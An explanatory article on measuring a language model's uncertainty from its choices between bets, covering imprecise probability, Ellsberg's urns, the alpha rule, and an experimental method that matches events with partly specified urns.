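# Inferring a language model's uncertainty from its choices

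## What does it mean to infer a model's uncertainty from its choices?

People use large language models for forecasts, diagnoses and advice, and often need to know how sure the model is. The usual way to find out is to ask it for a number. Another way is to have the model choose repeatedly between a bet on the uncertain event and a bet with known odds, then work out which probabilities would explain its choices. Economists developed this approach for people, and researchers have only recently begun to apply it to language models.

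Suppose a user asks a model how likely a river is to flood this spring, and the model writes "between 60% and 80%". In fresh conversations, the user then gives the model a series of forced choices, in which it must pick one of two options. One option pays $100 if the river floods. The other is a reference lottery, which pays $100 with a stated probability. The model picks the flood bet when the lottery's probability is 45% or lower, and the lottery when it is higher. When the user repeats this with a bet that pays if the river does *not* flood, the model switches to the lottery at 35%.

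An agent with a single probability for the flood would have two switch points that add up to 100%, but the model's add up to 80%. If the model is cautious, and values each bet by the least favourable probability in its range, its picks imply that the flood has a probability of between 45% and 65%. That range overlaps with the one the model wrote, but somebody deciding whether to pay for sandbags could well decide differently with one range than with the other. Without the assumption that the model is cautious, the same picks fit other ranges.

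Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a simpler case of the same kind, in which a model puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such a bet wins two dollars for every dollar staked, so it breaks even at a probability of one third, and at 60% it gains 80 cents per dollar on average. A model that turns it down acts as if the event were much less likely than it wrote, or as if it disliked bets. Smolin and Wilder say a model has a degree of belief to the extent that one number inferred from some of its outputs predicts the others. This definition applies whether or not the model has an inner life.

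### Probability as a price

The link between choices and probabilities goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a betting rate. If a ticket pays 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, someone who gives the event probability *p* and buys the ticket at price *c* expects to gain *p* − *c*. They expect to gain by buying below *p* or selling above it, so *p* is their fair price. An observer who sees them buy at 0.55 and refuse to buy at 0.65 can infer that *p* lies between the two without asking for it.

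Researchers can write such a test for any probability threshold. The bets in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) offer a choice between a certain reward of 100 and an uncertain reward of 100 divided by the threshold, paid only if the event occurs. For a threshold of 0.4, the uncertain reward is 250, and an agent that maximises expected money takes it only if it gives the event a probability of at least 0.4.

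An agent's prices must also be consistent with each other. An agent that will pay 0.70 for a ticket on rain and 0.40 for a ticket on no rain spends 1.10 to collect 1, whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an agent avoids it only if its prices obey the rules of probability. Language models can break these rules. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the forecasts of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed a sure profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked in 48 of 100 cases, each covering one stock on one day. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%.

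### From one price to a range

De Finetti's agent buys and sells a bet at the same price, but many agents have a lower price for buying than for selling. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* describes a television contestant who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Suppose he knows only that the urn holds no black balls. If he is cautious, he will pay up to 5,000 euros to play, because all the balls might be red. After drawing a ball but before seeing it, he will sell the prize only for more than 10,000 euros, because all the balls might be green. At a price between these, such as 7,000 euros, he will neither buy nor sell.

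An event's lower probability is the highest price at which the agent will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and its upper probability is the lowest price at which the agent will sell that ticket. Strictly, these prices are limits, and the theory does not specify what the agent does at exactly those prices. The interval between them is the probability range, or credal range, and it shrinks to a single fair price when the two are equal. Selling a ticket on the flood for 0.65 leaves the seller in the same position as buying a ticket against the flood for 0.35. The upper probability of an event is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, which is why the switch at 35% gave an upper end of 65%.

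An agent that assigns an event a range of probabilities can decline both sides of a bet on it, whereas an agent with a single probability never has reason to, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. If an agent with a range is forced to choose a side and the odds fall inside that range, something other than the range has to determine its choice.

The range comes from a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent the agent's beliefs. The set is like a committee whose members each give a precise probability for an event. The lower probability is the lowest one given, and the upper probability is the highest. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, connects credal sets to the betting interpretation through the result that lower probabilities are coherent exactly when they are the lowest values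 given by some set of distributions.

However, the range holds less information than the set. In Walley's example, someone judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements give a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. But those ranges also allow a distribution with a win at 1/3 and a draw at 1/2, which contradicts the second judgement. Even a perfect measurement of the range for each outcome would not show how the agent ranks the outcomes against each other.

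### Two kinds of 50%

If a coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, it is reasonable to assign heads a probability of 50%. The same probability seems reasonable for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, since nothing favours either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this pair to separate the balance of evidence, which is even in both cases, from the weight of evidence, which only the tossed coin has. A range of probabilities can represent this difference, which a single number cannot. The range is the single point 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, and everything from 0 to 1 for the coin of unknown bias.

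Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows in how much new evidence changes the probability. With an even spread over all possible biases, one head raises the untossed coin's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, but after fifty heads in a hundred tosses, another head raises it only from 0.500 to about 0.505. This is true, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin, as many people do. Benétreau-Dupin's *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2018) argues that the even spread also assumes too much, because it makes any interval three times as probable as one a third as long, which someone who knows nothing about the bias has no grounds to assert.

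The same ambiguity arises with language models. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with the co-hosts England and Wales as separate options. A model could give them equal probabilities because it has good information and finds both answers equally defensible, or because it has no idea. Yang and colleagues call the first state indifference and the second ignorance. Narrow probability ranges would indicate indifference, and wide ones ignorance.

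Choices can show whether a model distinguishes known odds from unknown ones. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between two urns offering the same prize, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and the other with an unspecified mix. Most models picked the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. This suggests that they make the distinction, but the urn is a textbook problem, and a model could reproduce the textbook answer without treating other unknowns the same way.

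A range may be wide because the evidence conflicts, even when there is plenty of it, so width is not a reliable measure of how little evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the case of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom reports that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails.

### Four measures and the access they need

Choice-based measures infer a probability or a range from many choices between bets. They need only the model's text output, so they work on closed models, which are available only through a company's interface. However, they require many questions and an assumption about how beliefs turn into choices. Repeating a question can also change the choice (choice noise), and the stakes are imaginary. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that it is hard to give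 a model a credible incentive, so they avoid assuming what it values.

Stated confidence is a single probability or score that the model writes when asked how sure it is, and a stated range is a pair of such numbers. Yang and colleagues ask the model for the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible one. These methods also need only text output, and may need only one question.

Sampling spread is how much a model's answers differ when a user asks it the same question several times. Measuring it requires text output, repeated calls and some randomness in how the model picks its words. For open-ended questions, it also requires a way to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

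Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer assigns to the words of an answer. The layer computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D can be read directly. For an open question, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a method in which the model answers and then judges whether its answer is true. The probability it assigns to "true" is the confidence score. Both methods require access to the model's weights or an interface that returns the probabilities. Many leading models offer neither, which is a large part of why research has relied so heavily on stated confidence.

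### How to score a measure of confidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

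Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' scale. It is commonly measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. In practice, discrimination is useful for withholding the answers with the lowest confidence, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on the answers that remain.

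A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer 70% confidence. Its calibration error is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and withholding half the answers leaves accuracy at about 70% because the scores don't show which half to withhold. Suppose another model also gets 70 right, but gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.80, or about 0.25, which is poor. Yet its AUROC is 1, and the 50 answers with the highest confidence are all correct. A simple rescaling fitted on earlier answers could fix the second model's calibration, at least while the questions stay similar, but no rescaling can make the first model's scores separate right answers from wrong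 ones.

These scores all take one number per answer. To score a range this way, a researcher must first reduce it to a single number, such as its lower end or its width, and the result may depend on that choice.

### Why look at choices at all

One reason to infer a model's uncertainty from its choices is that the numbers models state are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so much of what might distinguish one answer from another is lost. A model can instead make choices against a finely graded series of lotteries without having to write a number.

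The other reason is that a model's choices can conflict with the probabilities it states. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation bet on forecasting questions, and they often bet against their own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions in medical cases carried information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Neither finding shows that probabilities inferred from choices are more accurate than stated ones, because a probability can match what drives a model's decisions and still be badly wrong about the world.

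The case for inferring uncertainty from choices has also weakened as models have improved. Smolin and Wilder found far fewer mismatches in the most capable models, whose written probabilities predicted the rest of their behaviour fairly well. When a single probability is all that is needed, asking the model for it may be enough. But all three studies compare choices with a single probability, so they don't show whether a model that writes "between 60% and 80%" also bets as if that were its range.

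## How do choice experiments recover a person's probability range?

In the flood example, the model's two switch points gave a range of 45% to 65% only because the calculation assumed the model was fully cautious. Economists who study people also don't know how cautious their subjects are. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, a manuscript by Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill for the *Review of Economic Studies*, addresses this problem by comparing bets on an event with bets on urns whose contents the person only partly knows.

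The method extends an older one that finds a person's matching probability, the winning chance at which a reference lottery is exactly as attractive to her as a bet on the event. Suppose a bet pays €20 if it snows in Paris on a certain day. An experimenter offers a lottery with the same prize and a 50% chance of winning. If the person takes the lottery, the next one has a 25% chance, and if she takes the snow bet, it has a 75% chance. Each choice halves the interval that can contain her matching probability. Because every option pays the same €20, how much she values the money doesn't affect her choice. If she has a single probability for snow, it equals her matching probability.

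### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. He imagined two urns like those in *Sparks of Rationality*, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour the person bet on. Within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. But most prefer the urn with the known ratio, whether they are betting on red or on black.

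An observer who took these preferences as judgements of probability would conclude that red and black are both more probable in the known urn than in the unknown one. This is impossible, because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each urn. Ellsberg concluded that one cannot infer probabilities from such choices. His evidence was informal, and he noted that a small minority of people prefer the unknown urn for both colours. He did not regard the majority's behaviour as confused. In his account, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they do not expect the worst.

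Probability ranges can explain the pattern. Each colour has a single probability in the known urn and the full range from 0 to 1 in the unknown one, as with the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias. Someone who gives more weight to the low end of a range than to the high end will prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins.

### Why two matching probabilities are not enough

A common way to formalise this is the alpha rule, which economists call Hurwicz α-maxmin expected utility. If an event has lower probability L and upper probability U, a bet on it is worth

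αL + (1 − α)U

as a fraction of the value of the prize. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the person's ambiguity attitude. At α = 1 only the low end counts, as with the fully cautious model in the flood example. At α = 1/2 the bet is worth the midpoint of the range, and below 1/2 the high end gets more weight.

The alpha rule also allows the same person to avoid unknown odds in some cases and seek them in others. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (Hill, 2019) reports a later remark by Ellsberg that many people would rather bet on a colour from the unknown urn when the urns have ten colours instead of two. Under the rule, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 1 − α however many colours there are, because the range is still 0 to 1. A person with α = 0.8 values that bet at 0.2, which is less than the known urn's 0.5 with two colours but more than its 0.1 with ten.

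A bet's value under the alpha rule is also its matching probability. Since the opposite event has a range from 1 − U to 1 − L, the two matching probabilities are

M(event) = αL + (1 − α)U

M(opposite) = α(1 − U) + (1 − α)(1 − L)

and their sum is

M(event) + M(opposite) = 1 − (2α − 1)(U − L)

The sum falls short of 1 by the width of the range multiplied by 2α − 1, so a small shortfall can come from a narrow range or from a mild attitude (α near ½). Subtracting one matching probability from the other gives L + U − 1, which does not depend on α, so the pair still determines the midpoint of the range.

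Abdellaoui and colleagues give an example in which a person has seen four draws, one of them green, from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips. If her matching probabilities are 0.66 for yellow and 0.26 for green, the midpoint for yellow is 0.70. The two matching probabilities sum to 0.92, so the shortfall is 0.08. If α is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.2 times the width, so the width is 0.4 and the range runs from 0.5 to 0.9. If α is 0.9, the shortfall is 0.8 times the width, so the width is 0.1 and the range runs from 0.65 to 0.75. The same choices could therefore come from someone who is very unsure what is in the bag but barely minds the uncertainty, or from someone who is fairly sure but minds it a lot. At α = 1/2, the shortfall is zero whatever the width, so even a person with a very wide range chooses as if she had a single probability.

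Asking about more events does not solve the problem, because each new event adds two unknown ends as well as two matching probabilities. The unknowns always outnumber the matching probabilities by one.

Richer choices can fail to identify the range in the same way. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which people divided a budget among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone puts a weight of 1/2 on the worse of the two uncertain payoffs and 1/6 on the better. She could have α = 3/4 and a range from 0 to 2/3 for each uncertain asset, or α = 1 and a range from 1/6 to 1/2. Both give every portfolio the same value, so no number of portfolio choices could distinguish them.

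Some researchers deal with this by assuming that a person mixes a single probability distribution with a fixed share of complete ignorance, which gives every event a probability range of the same width. Abdellaoui and colleagues object that this assumes precise probabilities in the very situations where people may not have any. In their study of exam marks, the width differed between events.

Another approach lets people divide a stake between betting for an event and betting against it. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) shows that someone who mixes the two bets at several odds reveals a range of probabilities for the event. However, the method does not show how wide the range is for people who like ambiguity.

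### Matching an event with a partly specified urn

Hill's solution is to compare the event with urns whose probabilities are themselves known only to within a range. In his example, Ann can bet $50 on whether the US Federal Reserve will raise interest rates before the end of the year. She would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than bet either for or against a rise. But she prefers either of those bets on the rise to a bet on an urn of 100 red and blue balls in an unknown ratio. Between these extremes are urns of 100 balls with a guaranteed minimum of each colour. Ann might find an urn with at least 25 balls of each colour exactly as attractive as the event, whichever side she bets on. The probability of drawing red from that urn is between 0.25 and 0.75, which suggests that her range for a rise is the same.

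Such an urn exists only if Ann's attitude to imprecision is consistent. Hill's central axiom therefore excludes people who prefer both the fully known urn and the fully unknown urn to either bet on the event, since the first preference indicates that they dislike imprecision and the second that they like it.

If at least a proportion r of the balls are red and at least a proportion b are blue, the probability of red lies between r and 1 − b. This interval is a person's matching range for an event if they are indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue.

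The two indifferences mean that the urn and the event have the same pair of matching probabilities. The difference between the two probabilities in a pair depends only on the midpoint, so the urn and the event have the same midpoint. The two pairs also have the same sum, so 2α − 1 times the urn's width equals 2α − 1 times the event's width. Unless the attitude α is exactly 1/2, the factor 2α − 1 cancels and the widths are equal.

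The two people whom matching probabilities could not separate choose differently when offered bets on an urn with at least 50 red and at least 10 blue balls out of 100. For the person with the wide range and α = 0.6, a bet on red is worth 0.66 and a bet on blue 0.26, the same as the corresponding bets on the bag. For the person with the narrow range and α = 0.9, the urn bets are worth 0.54 and 0.14, so she prefers the bag for both colors.

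### Searching for the right urn

An experimenter cannot try every urn, so Abdellaoui and colleagues search for the matching one in stages. In each stage, the person sees one urn and makes two forced choices. One is between betting on the event and betting on red, and the other is between betting against the event and betting on blue. If α is above 1/2, the four possible pairs of answers have the following meanings.

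| Event or red? | Against the event or blue? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | The urn's range lies within the person's range |
| Event | Against the event | The urn's range contains the person's range |
| Red | Against the event | The urn's range is centred too high |
| Event | Blue | The urn's range is centred too low |

Suppose the person with the range from 0.5 to 0.9 sees an urn with at least 40 red balls and no guaranteed blue ones, which has a range of 0.4 to 1. She bets on the bag both times. With a second urn, whose range is 0.6 to 0.8, she bets on the urn both times. So her lower probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, and her upper probability is between 0.8 and 1. Further urns narrow both intervals. If both ends of an urn's range are too high, the search can skip every urn whose ends are both higher still. The same applies to urns whose ends are both too low.

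The search runs for at most 12 stages, or 24 choices. It stops earlier if it locates the range to within 0.15, or a single probability to within 0.05. It moves towards urns with known contents until it finds an urn whose range lies within the person's range or contains it. Any error this causes should make people look more precise than they are.

### Why honest answers pay

The search result is provisional, and the person then checks and corrects it. She sees a scrollbar with two cursors, which set the minimum numbers of red and blue balls. As she moves the red cursor, the blue minimum stays fixed, and the screen shows which bet she has chosen for each urn. When few red balls are guaranteed, she bets on the event, and beyond some point she switches to betting on red. The blue cursor works the same way for bets against the event. She can move either switch point before confirming.

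Only these confirmed choices affect her payment. The computer draws one of them at random, and she plays the bet she chose. Suppose her matching range is 0.5 to 0.9, but she reports 0.6 to 0.9. If the computer draws an urn with at least 55 red and at least 10 blue balls, she plays the bet on the event, even though she prefers the bet on red. She gets the bet she prefers in every possible draw only if she reports her matching range. This method gets around a result in statistics that no continuous scoring rule can make an honest report of a range the strictly best answer.

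The argument assumes that people consider each choice separately. But the range a person reports also determines which urns are on the list, and someone could exploit this. Abdellaoui and colleagues calculate that someone who did so would nearly always report 0 to 0, 0 to 1 or 1 to 1. Only one of their 233 subjects gave answers like these for more than half of the events.

Hedging would be harder to spot. If the computer is equally likely to pick either of two choices for payment, someone who bets on an event in one and against it in the other has an even chance of winning whether or not the event happens. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment with Ellsberg's urns in which paying for one random choice roughly halved the measured ambiguity aversion. The method detects the width of a person's probability range through their reaction to it, and hedging weakens that reaction.

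### What the experiments found

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the method on 233 students in three experiments, interviewing each student individually for about an hour. Each student received €10 and could win another €20 from the bet that the computer drew. If that bet was on an urn, the student filled the urn by counting out the guaranteed balls and adding the rest from another urn of unknown composition.

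In one experiment, 101 students bet on the colour of the next chip from bags of 100 green and yellow chips. For each bag, they knew the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, of which a quarter or half were green. Each student went through the choice procedure for three of the bags and stated a range on a slider for the other three, without payment for accuracy on the slider.

| Earlier draws | Share green | Median width from choices | Median width of stated ranges |
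|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The ranges inferred from choices were narrower when students had seen more draws. Each student faced both the 4-draw and 100-draw bags, so differences between groups of students can't explain the narrowing. When half the draws were green, 49 of 51 students had a wider range after 4 draws than after 100, and when a quarter were green, 45 of 50 did. This is good evidence that the method measures something related to how much information a person has.

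Abdellaoui and colleagues also compared the ranges with the probability that a Bayesian would reach after initially treating all compositions as equally likely. After one green chip in four draws, for example, this benchmark is 1/3. The students' ranges contained the benchmark for 80% of events and missed it by less than 0.06 on average for the rest. This test is weak for wide ranges, which are likely to contain the benchmark wherever it falls, and a range from 0 to 1 always does.

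The other two experiments used events outside the laboratory. Eighty students in Paris bet on whether the minimum temperature on an unidentified winter day in Paris or Sydney was below a given value. Fifty-two students at the business school HEC Paris bet on candidates' marks in two entrance exams they had taken themselves, one in mathematics and one in summarizing a text. Students consider the marking of the summary exam less predictable. The median student's average width was 0.23 for Paris and 0.28 for Sydney, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The median was 0.09 for mathematics and 0.14 for the summary exam, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

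Narrow ranges could still be inaccurate. Only about 2% of candidates had scored 12 or less out of 20 in mathematics, but the tables in an earlier version of the paper, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024), give median lower and upper probabilities of 0.20 and 0.32 for this event. The Paris students also overestimated the chance of very cold days. For a temperature that about 10% of days fall below, their median lower and upper probabilities were 0.29 and 0.55.

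Individual answers were also noisy. A day below 2°C is also below 5°C, so both ends of the range should rise with the temperature in the bet. Many students gave ranges that did not always follow this pattern, though simple matching probabilities for the same Paris events had about as many violations. Violations were rare in the exam study, where students could see all their ranges for an exam together and revise them.

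The confirming step also changed the search's result in 804 of 1,463 cases, according to the same tables. A method that used only the forced choices would therefore often have recorded a different range from the one the person endorsed. Many of the changes may have been small, though, since the search stops at a rough estimate, and only 71 of them turned a range into a single probability.

### Stated ranges compared with ranges from choices

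Stated ranges were about as wide on average as those inferred from choices with 4 or 20 earlier draws, but clearly wider with 100. When half of the 100 draws were green, the median stated width was 0.50, five times the width inferred from choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges are a fair substitute for choice-based ranges when estimating group averages, but may exaggerate imprecision when people have a lot of information.

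Some of the extra width may not reflect belief. For every bag, at least a quarter of the students stated an upper probability of 1, even when only 25 of 100 earlier draws had been green. It is unlikely that so many thought the bag might contain only green chips, especially when they had seen yellow ones drawn from it. Some may have left the cursor at the end of the slider or misunderstood the question, which was unpaid. Because the choices were paid, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference between choices and statements comes from payment.

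Across individual students, average width from choices and average stated width were only weakly correlated (0.23). A correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, though Abdellaoui and colleagues take it as a sign that stated ranges do fairly well at identifying people with wide ranges. The two averages come from different bags, which may have lowered the correlation. One measure cannot safely replace the other for judging how unsure a particular person is.

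Single stated probabilities agreed better with the ranges inferred from choices. They fell inside those ranges for 77% of events and were on average 0.05 below the midpoint.

### How much weight people give to the low end

Once the range is known, the matching probabilities of an event and its opposite determine α. The Paris students provided both, and their median α was 0.80. If the model in the flood example had an α of 0.80 instead of being fully cautious, its switch points of 45% and 35% would imply a range of about 38% to 72%, much wider than the original 45% to 65%.

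Dembo and colleagues found values of α only just above 1/2 for most of the 154 people in the budget experiment. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the α they report equals a person's attitude only if she considers every division of the unknown 2/3 possible. If her range is narrower, the same choices imply an α further from 1/2. The alpha rule explained the choices of 43% of people better than a model with a single probability distribution did, but the single distribution was better for 45%.

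### One attitude for urns and events

The method requires only that a bet's value depends on nothing except the prize and the two ends of the range, and that it rises with the lower end. The alpha rule does not have to hold exactly, so the method also covers people who overweight small probabilities, for example. Under these conditions, the person's range is always a matching range, although a second urn may sometimes match as well.

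The search makes a stronger assumption, that α is above 1/2. If someone's α is lower, the first two rows of the table of answers swap, the search moves in the wrong direction, and only the confirming step can correct it. For more than three quarters of the Paris students, the matching probabilities added up to less than 1 on average, as they should if α is above 1/2. The search may have gone wrong for the rest.

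The most important assumption is that a person has the same ambiguity attitude towards urns and events. If she does not, α no longer cancels. The midpoint is still correct, but the matching urn's width becomes

urn's width = event's width × (2α for events − 1) / (2α for urns − 1)

Suppose someone has an α of 0.9 for the weather and 0.7 for urns. A weather event with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 will then match an urn with a range of 0.3 to 0.7, which is twice as wide. If the two α values were reversed, the matching urn would have a range of only 0.45 to 0.55. Nothing in the choices would show the error, because in both cases some urn matches the event on both sides.

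Abdellaoui and colleagues defend the assumption of a single α by arguing that α represents a taste. They see this as consistent with economists' usual assumption that a person values money in the same way whether or not she knows the odds. But people might dislike ambiguity more in an unfamiliar subject than in a familiar one. The wider ranges for the summary exam could then partly reflect a stronger dislike of betting on it. This explanation is less plausible for the bags of chips, which differed only in the earlier draws, so the narrowing of the ranges between 4 and 100 draws is the best evidence that their widths reflect what people know.

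## What can forced choices reveal, and what do they hide?

The urn method measures the probability of one event at a time. Forced choices between ordinary bets can narrow down the probabilities of several events together, because each choice rules out some combinations of them. For example, if someone bets on a football team to win rather than draw, and both bets pay the same prize, she presumably thinks a win is at least as likely as a draw.

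### Turning picks into probabilities

Walley's football example shows how an observer can combine such picks. Let w, d and l be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which add up to 1. Suppose someone bets on a win over a draw, on a draw over a loss, and on "draw or loss" over a win. Her picks give three constraints:

w ≥ d

d ≥ l

d + l ≥ w

Since d + l = 1 − w, the last constraint means that the probability of a win is at most 1/2. A win is also the most likely of the three outcomes, so its probability is at least 1/3. A draw and a loss together have a probability of at least 1/2, and a draw is the more likely of the two, so its probability is at least 1/4. A draw is no more likely than a win, so its probability is at most 1/2. A loss is the least likely outcome, so its probability is at most 1/3, and it can be 0.

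These constraints are linear, meaning they add probabilities but never multiply them together. The distributions that satisfy them form a triangle with corners at (w, d, l) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The highest and lowest probabilities of any event occur at corners, so linear programming can find them quickly, even for many outcomes and hundreds of picks.

One more pick can narrow more than one range. If the person also prefers the bet on a win to a lottery with a 40% chance, w is at least 0.4. The win's range becomes 0.4 to 0.5, the top of the loss's range falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and the draw's range stays the same. If she then prefers a bet on a loss to the same lottery, no distribution fits all her picks. Either she made a mistake, or some of her picks weren't judgements of probability.

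### Three reasons for an apparent range

Someone with exact probabilities of 45% for a win, 35% for a draw and 20% for a loss would have made the same three picks. The observer would still calculate a range of 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, but only because they had asked too few questions. Five more picks against well-chosen lotteries would shrink that range from 17 percentage points to about half a point.

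Choice noise can also make an exact probability look like a range. Suppose an agent gives an event a probability p of 0.6, but sometimes picks the worse option when two options are close. A common model of this gives the chance that it picks the event over a lottery with winning chance q as

1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − q)))

where s is how sharply the agent responds to differences. If s is 20, the agent picks the event 88% of the time against a 50% lottery and 12% of the time against a 70% lottery. An observer who repeats each question ten times will probably see mixed answers for lotteries between 50% and 70%, and might conclude that this is the agent's range. With a hundred repetitions, rarer picks turn up, and the answers will probably be mixed from 40% to 80%. More data has made the apparent range wider, even though the agent's probability is exact.

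The third possible reason is that the agent's beliefs are imprecise, which is what a probability range is supposed to measure. Asking more questions doesn't remove this imprecision but can hide it. A cautious agent with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 prefers a bet on the event to any lottery with a chance of winning below 50%, and prefers the lottery if its chance is higher. If the observer only offers bets on the event, and not against it, this agent chooses exactly as an agent with a precise probability of 0.5 would, so more questions shrink the calculated range to 0.5.

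Bets against the event reveal the difference, because the cautious agent switches to the lottery at 30% rather than 50%. If the observer reads every pick as a judgement of probability, the constraints contradict each other. Choosing a 55% lottery over the event would mean that p is at most 0.55, while choosing a 35% lottery over the bet against it would mean that p is at least 0.65. The observer can recover the range of 0.5 to 0.7 by treating the agent's picks of the lottery as caution, as in the flood example, and using only the picks in which it took the uncertain bet.

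### When neither option is better

An agent with imprecise beliefs may have no preference between two options. Suppose its range for the probability of an event is 0.5 to 0.7. Probabilities above 0.6 favour a bet on the event over a lottery with a 60% chance of winning, and those below 0.6 favour the lottery, so the two options are incomparable for that agent. An indifferent agent considers the options equally good, so it would take the lottery if the chance of winning rose to 61%. The agent with the range would still have no preference.

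The alpha rule makes any two bets comparable because it gives every bet a definite value. An agent without such a rule must still pick one when the experimenter allows only two answers, and how it picks affects what the observer sees. The table compares five agents, one with an exact probability of 0.6 and four with a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

| Agent | Switch point, betting for the event | Switch point, betting against it | Sum |
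|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability, noisy choices | Gradual, around 0.6 | Gradual, around 0.4 | About 1 |
| Range, values each bet by its worst case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Range, takes the lottery if neither is better | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Range, takes the event bet if neither is better | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Range, tosses a coin if neither is better | Mixed from 0.5 to 0.7 | Mixed from 0.3 to 0.5 | About 1, using midpoints |

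An agent that dislikes unknown odds makes the same picks as one that cannot compare the options and takes the lottery by default. The agent that tosses a coin looks much like the noisy one, though an experimenter could tell them apart with enough repetitions. Against a 52% lottery, the coin-tosser picks the event half the time, while the noisy agent from the earlier example picks it 83% of the time. An agent might also take whichever option comes first, and its switch point would then move when the experimenter swapped the order.

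Incomparability can also make the calculation in the football example wrong. Suppose someone considers two distributions possible. One gives a win a probability of 0.5 and a draw 0.1, and the other gives a win 0.2 and a draw 0.6. If she is cautious, she bets on a win, because its lowest probability is 0.2 and a draw's is 0.1. The observer then infers that w ≥ d, although one of her distributions makes a draw three times as likely as a win. The observer could safely infer this only if she had been allowed to answer "neither" and had still chosen a win.

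### Giving people another answer

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reviews several experiments that let people avoid a choice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who could postpone a decision with people who had to make it. The forced choices were less consistent, which they took as a sign that some people could not rank the options. But people may also postpone a choice because they want to keep their options open or expect to learn more. Nielsen and Rigotti let people hand the decision to an algorithm. Halevy and colleagues object that this design did not reward honest answers, and that people who wanted to randomise could not train the algorithm to do so.

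Halevy and colleagues' own experiment let people randomise and report intervals. They showed 218 students at the University of Toronto pairs of shapes and offered bets on which had the larger area, with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, students set a lower and an upper bound on the chance of winning. The computer then drew a lottery with a given chance of winning. Students played the bet on the shape if that chance was below their lower bound, and the lottery if it was above their upper bound. A coin toss decided if it was between the two. Students could also set both bounds to the same number, which is an ordinary matching probability. A separate question let students choose directly between the two shapes or leave the choice to chance, with any odds they liked.

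A student with exact probabilities would report two single numbers that add up to 100%, and would randomise between the shapes only if both were 50%. Students behaved this way in 53% of rounds. In 41% of rounds, they reported an interval for at least one shape, and in nine out of ten of those rounds they also randomised between the shapes.

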